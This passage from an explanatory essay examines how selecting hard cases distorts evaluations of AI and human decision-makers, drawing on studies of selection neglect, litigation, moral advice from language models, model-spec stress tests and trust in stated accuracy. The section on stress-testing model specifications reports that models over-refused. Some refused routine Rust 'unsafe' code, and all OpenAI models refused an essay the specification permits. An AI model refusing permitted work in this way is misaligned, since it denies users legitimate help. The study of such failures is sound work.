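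Summaries can also mislead people about what a single system can do. Sequeira and Gervasio trained three agents to play Frogger, in which the player guides frogs across a road and then a river. They gave one agent an extreme penalty for falling into the river. In 2,000 test games, it never fell in, while the best agent fell in 2,395 times. Someone who saw only river accidents would therefore have picked the worst agent, which never got past the first level. The best agent reached level 4.6 on average, which required crossing the river repeatedly.

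Participants in Sequeira and Gervasio's study could form wrong expectations of an agent's performance when they saw only its good moments or only its bad ones. Summaries that included both frequent and infrequent situations gave them a more accurate idea of its general ability. This supports showing people a varied selection, but it doesn't isolate the effect of adding routine cases to hard ones, because how often a situation occurs doesn't necessarily reflect how hard it is.

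Another weakness of methods based on Q-values is that they use the system's own estimates to identify critical states. If a car hasn't learned the importance of red lights, its summary may omit them. The viewer then has to notice that something is missing, and the Pong participants showed only a weak tendency to do this.

### Whether people correct for a selection they know about

In *What You See Is All There Is*, Enke (2020) paid participants to estimate the average of six numbers that a computer had drawn at random from 50, 70, 90, 110, 130 and 150. Each participant saw one number and guessed whether the average was above or below 100. The computer then showed her all the remaining numbers on the side of 100 she had guessed, and added numbers from the other side only if it needed them to show three. Participants had to answer questions about this rule correctly before they could begin.

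In one round, participants saw four of six numbers (150, 110, 150 and 110), which average 130. Anyone who had guessed "above 100" could work out that the two hidden numbers were below 100. Such numbers average 70, so the best estimate for all six was 110. The average answer was 119. A control group that saw a 70 in place of each hidden number gave an average answer of 110, so participants could do the arithmetic when the missing information was on the screen.

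When Enke classified participants by the rule that best fitted their answers, 60% either corrected fully for the selection or just averaged the numbers they could see. Six practice tasks with feedback made no difference. An on-screen reminder to think about the hidden numbers cut the error by about half, which suggests that many participants could make the correction but hadn't thought of it.

López-Pérez, Pintér and Sánchez-Mangas (2022), in *Some conditions (not) affecting selection neglect*, varied how much participants knew about the selection. Each participant had a virtual urn in which the share of red balls was equally likely to be 10%, 40% or 60%. In each of ten rounds, the computer drew five balls, showed the participant every red one but only a tenth of the blue ones, and asked for a guess of the share of red balls in the urn. One group knew the exact rule, another knew only that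 some draws were hidden, and a third knew nothing about hidden draws. Each group had 62 students.

| What participants knew | Guesses of 60% red | Participants who won the prize for a correct guess |
|---|---|---|
| The exact rule | 31.3% | 54.8% |
| That some draws were hidden | 53.1% | 46.8% |
| Nothing about hidden draws | 56.6% | 38.7% |

Since 60% was the right answer about a third of the time, the group that knew the exact rule showed no sign of exaggerating the number of red balls. The group with only a vague warning exaggerated it about as much as the group with no warning. All three groups were similarly confident and grew more confident as the rounds went on, even when the balls on the screen were almost all red and no urn was more than 60% red.

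Knowing the exact selection rule was enough for people to account for the hidden evidence in the urn experiment but not in Enke's, probably because the urn problem is simpler. A participant who knows that the computer drew five balls and showed every red one can count the missing balls as blue. Enke also found that people neglected hidden numbers more when the calculation was more complex, even when the hidden numbers were just as easy to work out. Small errors may also have gone unnoticed in the urn experiment, because participants had only three answers to choose from.

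Other experiments suggest that people often fail to correct for selection even when they have the information they need. Esponda and Vespa (2018), in *Endogenous sample selection*, gave participants all the data required to account for it, and almost none responded optimally. In *Success stories cause false beliefs about success*, people saw examples of successful companies whose founders had either all dropped out of college or all graduated, and then bet on a new company. Those who saw the dropouts were 55 percentage points more likely to bet on a company founded by a dropout, even though participants acknowledged that the examples were biased.

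Something similar seems likely when people judge an AI system. A participant who knows only that the researchers "selected" the cases is much like the students who got the vague warning, and may still take a score of six out of ten to mean that the system is 60% accurate overall. But a case that looks hard might remind her that easier ones exist, whereas seeing a red ball gives no hint that there are blue ones. These experiments used numbers, balls and companies, so we can't tell from them which effect would be stronger.

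Even knowing the exact selection rule would help her less than it helped the students. In the number and urn experiments, the rule depended on what participants had to estimate, so they could infer a ball's colour from its being hidden. When researchers choose cases by difficulty, she can infer only that a missing case was easier, not whether the AI got it right. To narrow the wide range of possible accuracies described earlier, she needs the system's record on the cases she didn't see. Researchers could have told the camera-trap participants in one sentence that the AI had answered about 99 pictures in 100 by itself and been right on 97.8% of those.

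## Contested decisions in courts and in moral advice

Researchers could measure how often the camera-trap AI was right because every photograph either contains an animal or doesn't. Nobody can measure accuracy this way for a judge who decides which parent a child should live with, or for a chatbot that advises people whether to report a friend's tax fraud. Informed people disagree about such cases, and later events often don't settle who was right. Studies of contested cases therefore tend to measure whether participants approve of a decision, which may have little to do with how carefully it was made.

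### Approval without an answer key

Suppose informed opinion splits evenly on each of 20 custody disputes. One judge reads every file and weighs the arguments, and another tosses a coin. Participants with their own views of each dispute will agree, on average, with about ten of each judge's decisions. A participant who shares the careful judge's values may agree with 16 of that judge's decisions, but one with the opposite values will agree with only four. In the terms used earlier, average approval has a likelihood ratio of 1, so more participants or more disputes of the same kind won't help tell the judges apart. Ten routine disputes would quickly do so, because the coin-tossing judge would get about five of them wrong.

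When opinion splits unevenly, decision-makers who side with the majority get higher approval. If 70% of participants favour one side in every dispute, a judge who always picks that side gets 70% approval and the coin-tosser gets 50%. A careful judge who takes the minority view in four disputes out of ten gets 54%. This may be fair if the participants are well informed, because their majority view is some evidence of the right answer. It is much less fair if the participants have read only a short summary while the judge has read the file.

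Contested cases can still expose carelessness. The reasons for a decision usually include claims that are right or wrong, and a judge who gets the child's age wrong in a custody case has been careless, whichever parent should have won. Reviewers can also check the procedure, such as whether the judge heard both parents.

Reviewers can also test consistency by presenting each dispute twice, with the names and the order of the arguments changed. A careful judge who repeats her decision 95% of the time will match on all ten pairs in a set of ten about 60% of the time. A judge who tosses a coin will do so about once in 1,000 attempts, so a perfect match is about 600 times as likely from the careful judge. But a judge who always sides with the mother will also match on every pair. To detect this bias, reviewers have to change something that should matter and see whether the decision changes.

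*Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* describes an experiment in which US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a real appeal from an international tribunal. The researchers varied a weak precedent, which was legally relevant, and some characteristics of the defendant, which were not. Law professors predicted that the precedent would have the stronger effect, but it had no detectable effect. The test doesn't require knowing who should have won, but one appeal can't show how judges treat precedent in general, and a weak precedent may deserve little weight.

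In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. In 52 of them, researchers compared the models' verdicts with a reference standard, such as the judgments of experts or crowd workers. Researchers assessed consistency in only 28, and in only ten did they assess whether a verdict was reasonable, meaning within acceptable moral limits whether or not it matched a particular answer. Snoswell and colleagues want more work on consistency and reasonableness, because reasonable people may disagree on a moral question that has no single correct answer.

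A user who asks for advice only once can't check whether it is consistent. Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, found that ChatGPT's moral advice was inconsistent but influenced users even when they knew it came from a chatbot. Users also underestimated its influence on them. The study tested an early version of ChatGPT, and *Does a Smarter ChatGPT Become More Utilitarian?* warns that a chatbot's moral reasoning can shift markedly with each new version.

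### Which disputes reach a court

Legal scholars have worried about selected cases for decades. Priest and Klein argued in *The Selection of Disputes for Litigation* (1984) that disputes that go to trial are not representative of all disputes, because parties tend to settle the clear ones.

Klerman and Lee (2025), in *The Selection of Disputes at Forty*, explain how the model works. Every dispute has a position on a line, according to how far the defendant's behaviour departed from the legal standard. The plaintiff would win every dispute on one side of the standard and lose every dispute on the other. Both parties know where the standard is, but each estimates the position of their own dispute with some error, and uses that estimate to work out the plaintiff's chance of winning. They go to trial if

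P_p − P_d > (C − S)/J

where P_p and P_d are the plaintiff's and the defendant's estimates of that chance, C is the two sides' total cost of a trial, S is their total cost of settling, and J is the damages at stake.

If the damages are $100,000 and a trial costs the two sides $20,000 more than a settlement, they will go to trial when the plaintiff's estimate of her chance of winning exceeds the defendant's by more than 20 percentage points. A plaintiff who thinks the dispute lies exactly on the standard puts her chance at 50%. A defendant whose view of the facts is one standard deviation less favourable to her puts it at 16%, so they go to trial. If both views shift two standard deviations in the defendant's favour, the parties disagree about the facts as much as before, but they put the plaintiff's chance at about 2% and 0.1%, so they settle.

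Tried cases therefore cluster near the legal standard. As the parties' estimates become more accurate, these cases lie closer to the standard, with about half on each side, so the plaintiffs' win rate approaches 50% wherever the standard is. Priest and Klein argued for this result with diagrams, and Lee and Klerman (2016) later proved it in *The Priest-Klein hypotheses* for disputes in which both sides have the same amount at stake.

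In this model, the decision-maker's habits help determine which cases it sees. If judges start to favour plaintiffs, defendants will settle disputes they used to fight, and other disputes will become the close ones. Priest and Klein concluded that nobody could infer the legal standard from the win rate. The same problem would arise with an AI arbitrator if lawyers could predict its rulings well. The parties would settle most routine claims themselves, and the arbitrator's published decisions could look random even if it would have decided every routine claim correctly.

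In *Inferences from Litigated Cases* (2014), Klerman and Lee replied that the selection is only partial. Priest and Klein had assumed that about 99% of disputes settle, because only about 1% go to trial. But judges also dispose of many cases before trial, and Klerman and Lee put the settlement rate at around two-thirds in the United States and often 20% or lower elsewhere.

Suppose 200 of 1,000 disputes are close calls, all of which go to trial, and plaintiffs should win half of them whether the legal standard is strict or generous. Across all 1,000 disputes, plaintiffs should win 300 under the strict standard and 500 under the generous one. If the parties settle every clear dispute, plaintiffs win 50% of trials under both standards. If one clear dispute in ten also goes to trial, plaintiffs win 43% of trials under the strict standard and 50% under the generous one. That is a gap of about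 7 percentage points, compared with a gap of 20 points in the share of disputes plaintiffs should win.

Klerman and Lee find that, under a wide range of plausible assumptions, a large enough change in the law would show up in reasonably sized samples. Gelbach (2016) calls their support for using such data "unduly optimistic". Some evidence from employment discrimination cases supports Klerman and Lee. Researchers expected weaker claims during recessions, when people who lose their jobs have more reason to sue, and the plaintiffs' win rate did fall. However, such inferences concern the legal standard or the strength of the claims, and a win rate can't show whether judges decided individual cases correctly.

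Not every tried case is a close call, either. In one study that Klerman and Lee describe, experts reviewed medical malpractice files and judged whether the doctor had made an error. Of the claims that involved an error, 10% went to trial, compared with 23% of the others. Doctors may know better than patients what went wrong, and settle the claims they expect to lose. The pattern was reversed in thirteenth-century England, where judges for a time took jury verdicts even in criminal cases that the parties had settled. Juries found 37% of those defendants guilty, compared with 82% in cases without a settlement.

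A court's trial record may include many weak claims that a competent judge would easily reject. Priest and Klein's model seems to fit some areas of law better than others. Siegelman and Waldfogel (1999), in *Toward a taxonomy of disputes*, found that it fitted four of the six types of case they examined.

Where clear cases drop out, evaluating juries presents the same difficulty as evaluating contested decisions. *Jury Decision Making* observes that almost any verdict in the remaining cases will be reasonable. It suggests looking instead at how well jurors understand their instructions, how they use the evidence, and how their decisions compare with those of experts. Jurors often score below 50% on comprehension tests. But comprehension is an imperfect measure, because jurors who misunderstand an instruction may still reach a good decision.

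### How people rate judges they disagree with

Simon and Scurich (2011), in *Lay Judgments of Judicial Decision Making*, tested whether ordinary people look for the same signs of care when they evaluate a judge. They showed 700 participants three judicial decisions, each with one of four types of reasoning. They described the legal procedure as sound in every case and asked participants to evaluate how the judge had made the decision, whatever they thought of the outcome.

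Participants rated judges and their decisions favourably when they agreed with the outcome and unfavourably when they disagreed, as Simon and Scurich later summarised the results in *Effect of Expert Legal Commentary on Lay Judgments*. This happened with all four types of reasoning. Since every decision had followed proper procedure, the experiment can't show whether people would notice a judge who ignored it.

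If ratings follow agreement this closely, a judge's average rating depends heavily on which cases the researchers pick. Suppose people who agree with a decision rate the judge six out of seven and people who disagree rate her three. Her average will be 4.5 if opinion splits evenly and 5.4 if 80% agree with her. A researcher who compared two equally careful judges on different cases could easily mistake this gap for a difference in competence.

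### Moral advice from AI systems

In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni, Fernandes and colleagues (2024) asked participants to compare moral explanations by people and by GPT-4. The researchers used ten descriptions of bad behaviour from earlier research. Five described moral transgressions, such as robbing someone at gunpoint, and five described breaches of social convention, such as wearing a T-shirt to a funeral. Hardly anyone would defend armed robbery, so some of the ten cases are closer to routine than to contested.

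For each description, participants saw two short answers explaining why the act was or wasn't wrong. One was GPT-4's first attempt. The researchers chose the other from answers by 68 philosophy undergraduates, using those their raters ranked highest. Participants didn't know at this stage that a computer had written any of the answers.

The 286 participants rated GPT-4's answers higher on seven of ten measures, including intelligence, fairness and trustworthiness. When asked which answer they agreed with more, they chose GPT-4's in about two more of the ten pairs than the students', on average. At least for acts that nearly everyone condemns, participants had little reason to favour one answer for its verdict, so these ratings and choices are better evidence of quality than approval of a contested decision would be. But the comparison covers only short explanations, and writing them didn't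 require any difficult decisions.

Participants may also have been responding to style, as *Stylistic Language Drives Perceived Moral Superiority of LLMs*, a reply to the study, argues. GPT-4's answers were also longer, averaging 405 characters against 324.

Despite the good ratings, participants didn't have a high opinion of AI's moral competence in general. After learning that a chatbot had written half the answers, they rated their willingness to ask one for moral advice at 2.38 on a scale from one to five, and the likelihood that a computer could ever surpass a human in moral intelligence at 2.62. Aharoni and colleagues asked these questions only at the end, so we can't tell whether the ten answers had changed anyone's mind.

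Other researchers have used dilemmas from The Ethicist, a New York Times column in which the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah answers readers' letters. People presumably write to the column about problems they can't easily resolve, so its dilemmas are more likely to be contested. In *Can AI Provide Ethical Advice?*, Terwiesch and Meincke (2023) asked online participants, MBA students and a panel of ethics experts to rate how useful Appiah's advice and GPT-4's were. The ratings didn't differ significantly, according to Scientific American's *AI Chatbots Seem as Ethical as a New York Times Advice Columnist*.

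Danica Dillion, Kurt Gray and colleagues then compared Appiah with a newer model, GPT-4o, on 50 dilemmas from the column. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4o outperforms human experts in moral reasoning, study finds* reports that 900 participants rated GPT-4o's advice more morally correct, trustworthy and thoughtful than Appiah's, with no significant difference in nuance. Dillion and colleagues wrote that language models have in some respects reached human-level expertise in moral reasoning.

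Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, told Scientific American that it was wrong to assume crowd workers' quick judgments are more reliable than Appiah's. A hurried reader may find it hard to accept an answer that Appiah has thought about for a long time. The objection has less force against the earlier study, which included ethics experts, but experts who disagree can't provide a standard for grading the advice either. Terwiesch acknowledged that it is hard to separate the appeal of an AI's moral advice from the way the AI delivers it.

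These results support the claim that readers liked GPT-4o's advice on such letters at least as much as a respected columnist's. They don't establish whether the advice was right or whether the model handles simple moral matters reliably. *Advice quality and source disclosure shape trust in AI-generated ethical advice* reports that people's trust depends on both how good the advice is and whether they know its source.

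A broader set of situations can reveal faults that a set of dilemmas would miss. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a test in which two ChatGPT models predicted how people would rate 60 moral, immoral and neutral situations. The researchers compared these predictions with average ratings from 940 people. The two were highly correlated, so the models put the situations in roughly the right order, but the predictions differed clearly from people's ratings in 52 of the 60 situations. The models tended to rate good and neutral actions too favourably and bad ones too harshly. Both models are now old, and predicting an average rating is a different task from giving advice.

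### Sacrificial dilemmas and everyday morality

Many tests of moral judgment use sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone must decide whether to harm one person to save several, for instance by diverting a runaway trolley. Almost nobody faces such a choice. People more often have to decide whether to keep an inconvenient promise or admit a mistake at work, and someone with firm views about trolleys may handle these everyday decisions badly.

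Snoswell and colleagues found that 37 of the 69 papers they surveyed used artificial dilemmas, 24 used invented everyday scenarios, and 14 used cases from real life. One dataset contains more than 97,000 variants of the trolley problem. Adding more variants would measure a model's responses to trolley problems more precisely, but wouldn't show how it behaves in other situations.

Almost all the papers also used scenarios that already highlighted the morally relevant facts. Only one gave models unfiltered information and left them to find what mattered. In ordinary work, much of moral competence is noticing that a moral question exists. For example, a model could answer every published dilemma thoughtfully and still fail to notice, when summarising a company's emails, that one of them describes a cover-up.

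Sacrificial dilemmas are still useful for some purposes, such as comparing the judgments of people and language models. Garcia, Qian and Palminteri (2024), in *The Moral Turing Test*, found that both tended to reject the harmful option in morally complex dilemmas of this kind, but that the models were more sensitive to whether the harm was personal. A researcher can detect this difference without deciding which answers are right.

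Some findings may also carry over to everyday situations. In a dissertation at the University of Regensburg, Wolff found that AI advice was as persuasive as human advice in everyday moral decisions. Another experiment, which used both sacrificial and everyday dilemmas, showed participants advice from an AI and a person together. When the two disagreed, participants relied on what the advice said and how helpful it seemed. These experiments measured how people respond to advice, which could be equally persuasive whether it was good or bad.

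Researchers who study legitimacy have a better reason to choose contested cases. A decision-maker's legitimacy depends partly on whether people accept its authority when they dislike the result, and hardly anyone dislikes the result of a routine case. *Moral disagreement and the limits of AI value alignment* treats political legitimacy as separate from whether an AI's moral judgments are justified. It discusses MedEthEx, an early system that learned medical ethics from a professional ethicist's answers. MedEthEx needed a definite answer to every training case, so it couldn't learn from two ethicists who disagreed. At best, its advice approximates what one ethicist would say, and a patient who disagrees could reasonably ask why that ethicist's views should decide the matter.

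Researchers should separately report the ratings of participants who disagree with a decision. If these participants still rate a careful judge at four out of seven and a careless one at two, the careful judge has earned some acceptance that doesn't depend on agreement. An average over all participants would halve that difference if opinion split evenly and the people who agreed rated both judges the same. Even a clear result would show only how people accept contested decisions. They could accept an AI judge's authority without knowing that it mishandles simple claims.

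### Scenarios on which AI models disagree

Researchers can also find difficult cases without asking people, by looking for scenarios on which AI models disagree. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) did this in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* to find faults in model specifications, the documents that set out how AI companies want their models to behave. The approach resembles the disagreement summaries of game-playing agents described earlier, but it is used to evaluate the written rules.

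Zhang and colleagues began with 150,000 random pairs of values, such as business optimization and adherence to a task. They had AI models write more than 410,000 scenarios in which a request forces a chatbot to favour one value over the other. Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI then responded. For each value, another AI model scored every response from zero (strongly opposing the value) to six (strongly favouring it). Zhang and colleagues counted disagreement as high when the standard deviation of the scores for either value was at least 1.5.

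They then took 1,000 scenarios from each of three groups and had three AI models judge whether five OpenAI models had followed OpenAI's specification. In the table, a response fails if at least two of the three judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios | All five models pass | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all twelve models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
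| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last row alone could give the mistaken impression that OpenAI's models usually break their own rules. Part of the rise in the middle column is almost inevitable, because five very different responses are more likely than five similar ones to include a bad one. Zhang and colleagues therefore focus on scenarios in which all five models fail, because if such varied responses all break the rules, the rules may conflict. Even the random sample doesn't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use, since the researchers designed every scenario to force a conflict between values.

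The evaluators also acted as AI judges, applying a written code to particular cases, and they often disagreed. Each pair agreed on 68% to 77% of responses. Claude 4 Sonnet found fault with 48.1% and OpenAI's o3 with 35.5%, so these two would have agreed about half the time if they had flagged responses at random at those rates. One case involved a home-school science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change at the parent's request. o3 accepted the response because it contained no false statements, but Claude 4 Sonnet objected to the omission. Zhang and colleagues attribute most such disagreements to different readings of the specification rather than to mistakes. The agreement rate therefore can't show how accurate any of the three would be on a clear violation.

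Models can also disagree about cases on which informed people would agree. One request was for code using "unsafe" types in Rust, a programming language in which "unsafe" is an ordinary technical term. The request is routine for a programmer, but some of the larger, more capable models refused it, while smaller ones correctly treated it as harmless.

Selecting scenarios by disagreement will also miss many errors that the models share. All the OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good, which Zhang and colleagues consider a violation of the specification's rule on presenting views from across the spectrum of opinion. Such shared failures occurred in 0.7% of scenarios where the OpenAI models disagreed little and 9.7% of those where they disagreed most. But if low-disagreement requests were 20 times as common as high-disagreement ones in real use, and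 these rates held, the low-disagreement requests would account for more of the shared failures.

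## Adding routine cases to the set

Researchers might pad a set of hard cases with routine ones to estimate the system's overall accuracy, or to give participants a fairer impression of the system. Estimating accuracy takes a few hundred routine cases, and participants don't have to see any of them. Giving participants a fairer impression is harder, because they can look at only a few dozen cases and may not interpret them as the researchers intend.

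### What routine cases add to the estimate

Once a researcher has also measured accuracy on routine cases, she can estimate overall accuracy with the formula given earlier, weighting the accuracy on each kind of case by how common that kind is.

Accuracy on hard and routine cases must be weighted by how often each kind occurs in the real work, because the raw score depends on how many of each the test set includes. Suppose a system gets 12 of 20 hard cases right and all 20 routine ones, for a raw score of 80%. If the set had 60 routine cases and the system got them all right, the raw score would be 90%. If 5% of real cases are hard, the weighted estimate is 98% for both sets.

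A perfect score on 20 routine cases is weak evidence that a system is nearly perfect on such cases. A system that gets 14% of routine cases wrong has about a 5% chance of getting 20 in a row right, so a researcher can't rule out an error rate of up to 14% at the usual 95% confidence level. As a rule of thumb, this upper limit is about 3/n after n cases without an error. The table assumes that 5% of real cases are hard and that the system gets exactly 60% of those right.

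| Routine cases checked, with no errors | Highest plausible error rate on routine cases | Lowest plausible overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3% |
| 20 | 14% | 85% |
| 100 | 3% | 95% |
| 300 | 1% | 97% |

The first 20 routine cases raise the lowest plausible accuracy by 82 points, and the next 280 raise it by only 12. Those 12 points still matter because a system with 85% accuracy makes five times as many errors as one with 97%.

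A researcher can avoid weighting by keeping hard and routine cases in their natural proportions, so that the raw score estimates overall accuracy. But 20 hard cases would then need 380 routine ones, and 20 is enough for only a rough estimate of accuracy on hard cases.

### A design for 50 hours of expert time

Suppose the researcher has 50 hours of expert time to establish the correct answers. A hard case takes an hour, because three experts each need 20 minutes, and a routine case takes one expert two minutes. She has time for 40 hard cases and 300 routine ones.

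If the system gets 24 of the 40 hard cases and 299 of the 300 routine ones right, its raw score is 95.0% and its weighted estimate is 97.7%. The 95% range for accuracy is about 43% to 75% on hard cases and about 98.2% to nearly 100% on routine ones. If both ranges contain the true values, overall accuracy is between about 95.4% and 98.8%. The hard and routine cases contribute about equally to the width of that range, so she has divided the 50 hours sensibly.

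She also needs to know what share of cases are hard. If the real share were 3% instead of 5%, the estimate would be 98.5%, and if it were 8%, the estimate would be 96.5%. Sorting 400 randomly chosen records into hard and routine would usually give the share to within about two percentage points.

Whoever sorts the cases as routine or hard shouldn't see the system's answers. An expert who knows the system got a case wrong may decide the case was hard after all, which would make the system's routine work look better than it is.

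The 300 routine cases should also be a random sample of real routine work. A researcher who picks them by hand will probably choose the plainest ones and leave out the odd date formats and badly scanned forms that a system might fail on. A small random sample can also miss these. If they make up 5% of routine cases, a random sample of 20 will include none of them about 36% of the time.

### What participants would make of a padded set

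Participants can't realistically look at 400 cases, which would take more than three hours at 30 seconds each. A padded set might therefore have 20 hard cases and 20 routine ones. A participant who took the system's raw score of 80% on this set as its overall accuracy would still underestimate it by 18 points. Padding reduces the error, but the researchers in effect choose the score when they decide how many routine cases to include.

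The earlier likelihood ratios show that 20 routine cases can reveal a badly unreliable system but not a small difference in reliability. If a system gets 90% of routine cases right, about 88% of participants who see 20 random ones will see at least one error. If it gets 99% right, only 18% will. Researchers lose even this benefit if they choose the routine cases after checking the AI's answers, as they often do with hard cases.

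Giving each participant a different random sample of routine cases would help the researchers more than the participants. Two hundred participants with 20 cases each would see 4,000 cases in total, enough for the researchers to estimate routine accuracy well if somebody has checked the answers, but each participant would still have to judge from only 20.

Adding routine cases may also change few minds. Before seeing any results, people in the mathematics experiment described earlier expected ChatGPT to get about 90% of the easiest problems right. A run of routine successes would mostly confirm what they already expected, though a single routine failure could shock them.

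### Selected and representative questions

Psychologists studying how well people judge their own knowledge have directly compared selected questions with representative ones. In a typical experiment, people choose between two answers to a general-knowledge question and say how confident they are, from 50% to 100%. Their average confidence is usually higher than the share of questions they get right, a pattern called overconfidence.

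Gigerenzer, Hoffrage and Kleinbölting (1991), in *Probabilistic Mental Models*, argued that much of this overconfidence came from the choice of questions. People often answer by using a cue. Someone who doesn't know which of two German cities is larger may remember that only one has a football team in the top league, and choose that one. Among West German cities with more than 100,000 inhabitants, this cue was right 91% of the time, so a person who had learned that from experience would be right to feel 91% confident. But quiz writers like surprising questions, such as whether New York or Rome is farther north. If they pick many pairs for which the usual cue fails, the same person will feel as confident as ever and be wrong more often.

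To test this, Gigerenzer and colleagues randomly drew 25 of the 65 West German cities of that size and asked 80 students which city was larger in each of the 300 possible pairs. The students also answered 50 general-knowledge questions from an earlier study.

| Questions | Correct answers | Average confidence | Overconfidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected general-knowledge questions | 52.9% | 66.7% | 13.8 points |
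| Random pairs of cities | 71.7% | 70.8% | −0.9 points |

Accuracy was 19 points lower on the selected questions, but confidence was only 4 points lower, so the students only partly noticed that these questions were harder. Warning half of them about overconfidence did not change their confidence.

The two sets also differed in subject, so Gigerenzer and colleagues picked 50 of the city questions to match the general-knowledge questions in difficulty. Overconfidence reappeared, which suggests that the subject wasn't responsible. But because the researchers had selected these questions for being difficult, the result can't show whether selection or difficulty caused the overconfidence.

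Critics, including the psychologists Griffin and Tversky, said that representative questions were too easy to reveal overconfidence. Several studies then found overconfidence with difficult questions. In response, Juslin, Winman and Olsson (2000) reviewed the existing data in *Naive Empiricism and Dogmatism in Confidence Research* and found a difference between selected and representative questions that difficulty alone couldn't explain. Juslin's own studies in the 1990s had supported the idea that representative questions reduce or eliminate overconfidence.

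Juslin and colleagues also argued that the link between difficulty and overconfidence is largely a product of how researchers measure the two. The confidence scale starts at 50%, so if people are guessing and get half the questions right, random error in their ratings can only push confidence above accuracy. Chance has a similar effect. If people are 75% confident and would get 75% right in the long run, a group that happens to score 70% will appear to have had a harder task and been overconfident. When Juslin and colleagues allowed for both problems in their review, the link almost disappeared.

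Representative questions may not remove overconfidence completely. Harvey (1997) concluded in *Confidence in judgment* that some remains. But the choice of questions clearly made a large difference in a second experiment by Gigerenzer and colleagues, with 97 students. Overconfidence was about two to four points on random pairs of cities and 14 to 16 points on selected questions.

This does not show that adding easy questions would have worked as well. Suppose the researchers had kept the 50 selected questions and added 50 that every student knew and felt sure about. Average overconfidence would have fallen from 13.8 points to about seven, but the students would have been just as overconfident on the original 50. The random pairs gave a fair picture because they included easy, middling and misleading questions in their usual proportions.

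After each block of 50 questions, the students also estimated how many they had answered correctly. On average, their estimates were about one too low for the selected questions and about nine too low for the random pairs. Gigerenzer and colleagues propose that the students were thinking of earlier tests, which tend to include tricky questions, and nobody had told them that these pairs were random. Participants who judge an AI system might also assume that researchers chose difficult cases, and so make allowances for errors on ordinary ones.

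These experiments measured people's confidence in their own answers, so they are only indirect evidence about how people judge someone else's decisions. They do suggest that researchers should tell participants how they chose the cases, including when the choice was random.

### When padding changes how common each answer is

Routine cases often share the same correct answer. For example, most scans in a cancer screening programme show no cancer, so adding routine scans to a set also lowers the share that show cancer.

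Suppose an AI flags 90% of scans with cancer and 10% of scans without it. In a set of ten scans with cancer and ten without, it will flag about nine with cancer and one without, so about 90% of its flags will be correct. If the researchers add 80 more scans without cancer, about half of its flags will be correct. In a screening programme where five people in 1,000 have cancer, about 4% will be. The AI's error rates are the same in all three settings, but a participant who learned from the first set to believe every flag would be wrong about most of them in the screening programme.

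Researchers have a good reason to use such a set anyway, because they would need about 2,000 ordinary screening scans to find ten cancers. They could correct their estimates by weighting, as before, but participants have no obvious way to correct their habits. Someone who expects cancer in every second scan may also search more carefully than someone who expects it in one of 200.

Weighting by how common cancer is assumes that the error rates stay the same, which they may not. A test can look excellent when researchers try it on very sick patients and healthy volunteers, but do much worse on patients with mild or early disease. Medical researchers call this spectrum bias. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (Ventura, Katzke and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of AI systems for detecting skin cancer, which found that these systems can match or beat non-specialist clinicians on curated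 test sets, but that their performance varies substantially between datasets and settings. Spectrum bias may partly explain this pattern. To account for it, a researcher needs more than two kinds of case in her formula, such as early and advanced disease, each with its own share and accuracy.

### Telling participants the accuracy instead

Researchers who have measured a system's accuracy could tell participants the figure. This takes one sentence instead of hundreds of cases, but participants may not believe it if they have just seen the system do worse.

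Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019), in *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, tested this with 1,994 online workers, who predicted whether people at speed-dating events would want to see their date again. After making a prediction, each worker saw a model's prediction and could switch to it. Some workers heard nothing about the model's accuracy, and others heard that it had been right for 60%, 70%, 90% or 95% of people in a large dataset. These figures were true because the researchers had built a model with each level of accuracy. All the models made the same predictions in the 40 cases workers saw.

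After 20 cases, the workers saw a screen showing their own score and that the model had been right in 80% of the cases. Before this, stated accuracy explained 6.1% of the variation in how often workers switched to the model's answer after first disagreeing with it. Afterwards, it explained 1.4%.

In a second experiment, with 757 workers, some learned that the model had got only 55% of the first 20 cases right. After that, it made no significant difference whether they had originally been told its accuracy was 60% or 90%. When the model had got all 20 right, the stated figure still mattered. A third experiment, with 1,042 workers, used stated accuracies of 50% and 90%, and this larger gap affected workers' behaviour even after they had learned of a 55% score. So people still use a stated figure once they have a score to compare it with, but they give it less weight.

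This is a problem for a study that uses only hard cases. Suppose participants hear that a system is 98% accurate and then see it get 12 of 20 cases right. A system with 98% accuracy would do that badly on 20 random cases about once in 400 million attempts. The participants, like the students who heard that their AI was about 76% accurate, can't tell whether the figure is wrong or the cases are unusual. The researchers would do better to say that the 20 cases come from the hardest 5% of the work, and that the system made one error in 300 routine cases. Yin and colleagues didn't test a statement like this. They gave workers a single accuracy figure and didn't explain how typical the 40 cases were.

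Boyd, Tinsley and colleagues (2022), in *The Value of AI Guidance in Human Examination of Synthetically-Generated Faces*, also tested false figures. People judged whether 18 faces were real or computer-generated, with advice from an AI that was right either 60% or 90% of the time. Each group had 50 people.

| What people heard about the AI | Agreement with the 60% accurate AI | Agreement with the 90% accurate AI |
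|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 55.8% | 62.8% |
| "60% accurate" | 55.7% | 62.4% |
| "90% accurate" | 59.6% | 65.4% |

Hearing the higher figure raised agreement by three or four points, which could easily be chance in groups of this size. Working with the more accurate AI raised agreement by about six or seven points. Boyd and colleagues conclude that people can detect how good an AI is without being told.

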